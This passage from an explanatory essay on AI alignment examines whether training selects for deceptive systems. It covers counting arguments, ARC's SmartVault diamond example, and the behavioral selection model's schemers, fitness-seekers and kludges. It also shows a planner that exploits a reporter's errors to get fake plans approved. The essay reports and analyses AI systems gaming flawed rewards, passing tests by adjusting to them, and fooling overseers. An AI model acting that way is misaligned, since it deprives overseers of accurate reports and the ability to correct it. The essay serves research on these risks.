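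They also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that comes close to a direct test of adversarial selection. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training, without that term, produced a network that scored 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one in parameter space. So very harmful models with low loss exist, and a deliberate search can find them, but ordinary gradient descent did not produce one.

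Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a similar case in 2024. He says a sound argument would have to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to each kind of model, which is much harder than counting the functions a network could compute. He also objects to the phrase "training selects for X" because it suggests conclusions nobody has established. Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy. He worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, and about states misusing AI.

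These arguments are strong evidence against adversarial selection but much weaker evidence against the human simulator. In these experiments, a network generalizes if it correctly predicts new labels from the same source. A human simulator does this when it calls glass a diamond in new lamp clips. Belrose and Pope also write that gradient descent shapes virtually all AI systems to mimic some distribution of training data. If human labels are the data, a system that mimics them would repeat the labelers' mistakes.

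They say that networks have an inductive bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, which could still help the truthful reporter. In an example from ARC's prize results, a robber repeatedly raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. He does it faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses the movement. The truthful reporter gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe."

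ARC doubts that this difference is reliable, because a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" to one of them could mean that the diamond is gone. The truthful reporter's answers would then be the ones that change abruptly.

### Do numbers count for anything?

Some commenters replied to Belrose and Pope that a good counting argument doesn't treat all functions equally. More parameter settings correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. These commenters still expect most simple goals to be ones that people don't want. Another commenter pointed out that techniques for avoiding overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new data, took years of deliberate work to develop,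 so their success doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable.

One participant in the discussion asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The participant also cited a coin game experiment in which an agent had learned to move right instead of going to the coin. Placing the coin at a random location in about 2% of training episodes fixed the problem. Many strange strategies would have fit the new data, but the agent learned the intended one.

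The equivalent fix for the SmartVault is to add a few correct labels on scenes that fool people. But nobody can correctly label the transistor theft, whereas the game's designers always knew where the coin was.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the weakness of counting. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The word "random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to draw the chord.

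The same problem arises with reporters. For 20 yes/no questions that no one has labeled, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely true. Counting sets of answers would give the truthful reporter a chance of about one in a million, while counting two kinds of reporter, truthful reporters and human simulators, would give it a chance of one half. Neither number measures how likely gradient descent is to produce a truthful reporter. The post recommends studying the selection process itself, although its author agreed in the comments that counting can give some evidence.

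ARC's argument about label errors doesn't rely on this kind of count. It compares the losses of particular reporters on particular labels, so a critic would have to show that the loss advantage is too small to matter or that training doesn't favor the reporter with the lower loss.

### Which motivations do flawed rewards favor?

In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a more detailed account of selection, to work out which motivations an AI system is likely to have after training. Mallen, who also worked on the quirky models, revisits it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

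In this model, "cognitive patterns" are the parts of a system's internal processing that drive its actions. The consequences of an action during training, such as a high reward, affect whether the pattern behind it still has influence when people use the system. The patterns whose actions do most to preserve that influence are the most likely to remain.

Three kinds of pattern do well by this measure. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers want influence after training to pursue some long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that happened to earn reward, such as telling users what they want to hear. All three exploit a flawed reward whenever they can, so they behave the same way in training.

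In the lamp example, a fitness-seeker would predict which answer the labeler will approve and give it, as the human simulator does. A kludge might combine a habit of telling the truth with a habit of calling glass a diamond under that lamp, making it a truthful reporter with an exception. A schemer would give the approved answer in order to be kept by the trainers. A pattern that always told the truth would lose reward on the 100 lamp clips and might lose its influence. These patterns match ARC's reporters only loosely, since the reporters need not want anything, but the flawed reward again selects against honesty without determining what replaces it.

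Simplicity might favor models that seek reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about how to achieve something else. The same is true of several related goals, so Redwood extends the concern to fitness-seekers in general.

The schemer comes closest to being an adversary. If it understands its situation, it can notice a new test and adjust its behavior to pass, which a fixed reporter can't do. But the adversary would then be the trained model, and training would still have been selecting for reward. A fitness-seeker could also become dangerous if it were capable enough to find new ways of achieving its goals. Mallen thinks a kludge fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out highly unfamiliar strategies competently.

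Mallen considers the model useful, especially for the short and medium term, but warns that it omits the system's own reflection, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also expects motivations to change during use as AI systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate, much as culture has shaped human motives since our ancestors evolved. The model is a way to reason about possible outcomes, and the follow-up reports no experiment on how often each occurs.

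### The planner

One part of the SmartVault, the planner, does select against the overseer. After training, it searches for action sequences that the reporter will approve, so any mistake the reporter makes can get a plan approved.

Suppose the planner considers a million plans. Ten keep the diamond safe, and 100 replace it with a fake that the reporter accepts. The reporter correctly rejects all the others. It is right about 99.99% of the plans, which would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen plans. But 100 of the 110 plans it approves are bad. If the planner picks one of these 110 at random, the owner loses the diamond 91% of the time.

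The result depends heavily on which reporter the owner has. Suppose that the reporter above is a human simulator, and that 5 of the 100 fakes rely on the lamp:

| Reporter | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that a random approved plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Truthful reporter with a narrow exception | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Human simulator | 10 | 100 | 91% |

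A short search would rarely reveal the problem. A planner that drew plans at random would consider about 9,000 on average before finding one that the human simulator approved. If it considered only 100, it would find an approved plan about 1% of the time. A powerful search finds approved plans reliably, and most of those plans are bad.

Assuming that the planner chooses randomly among approved plans may even be optimistic. Christiano points out that a faked scene can look much better to people than anything that could really happen. If the planner ranks plans by how good they look, it could choose a fake every time.

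Belrose and Pope, who doubt that training produces schemers, describe a similar failure. In their example, a hospital's system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They use the example to argue that searching harder doesn't turn the system into a schemer. It also shows that a system can exploit its overseer's errors without intending to.

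The planner adapts to corrections, unlike gradient descent on a fixed set of labels. If the owner teaches the reporter to recognize 90 of the 100 fakes, the planner can still choose one of the other 10, and a plan picked at random from those approved would be bad half the time. But the planner selects fakes because the reporter approves them, and doesn't look for the most harmful plan.

The planner searches over plans, not reporters, so it doesn't affect which reporter training produces unless the trainers use its approved plans as new training data. If they do, and the same fakes fool both the labelers and the reporter, 100 of every 110 new labels will be wrong, and all of those mistakes will favor the human simulator.
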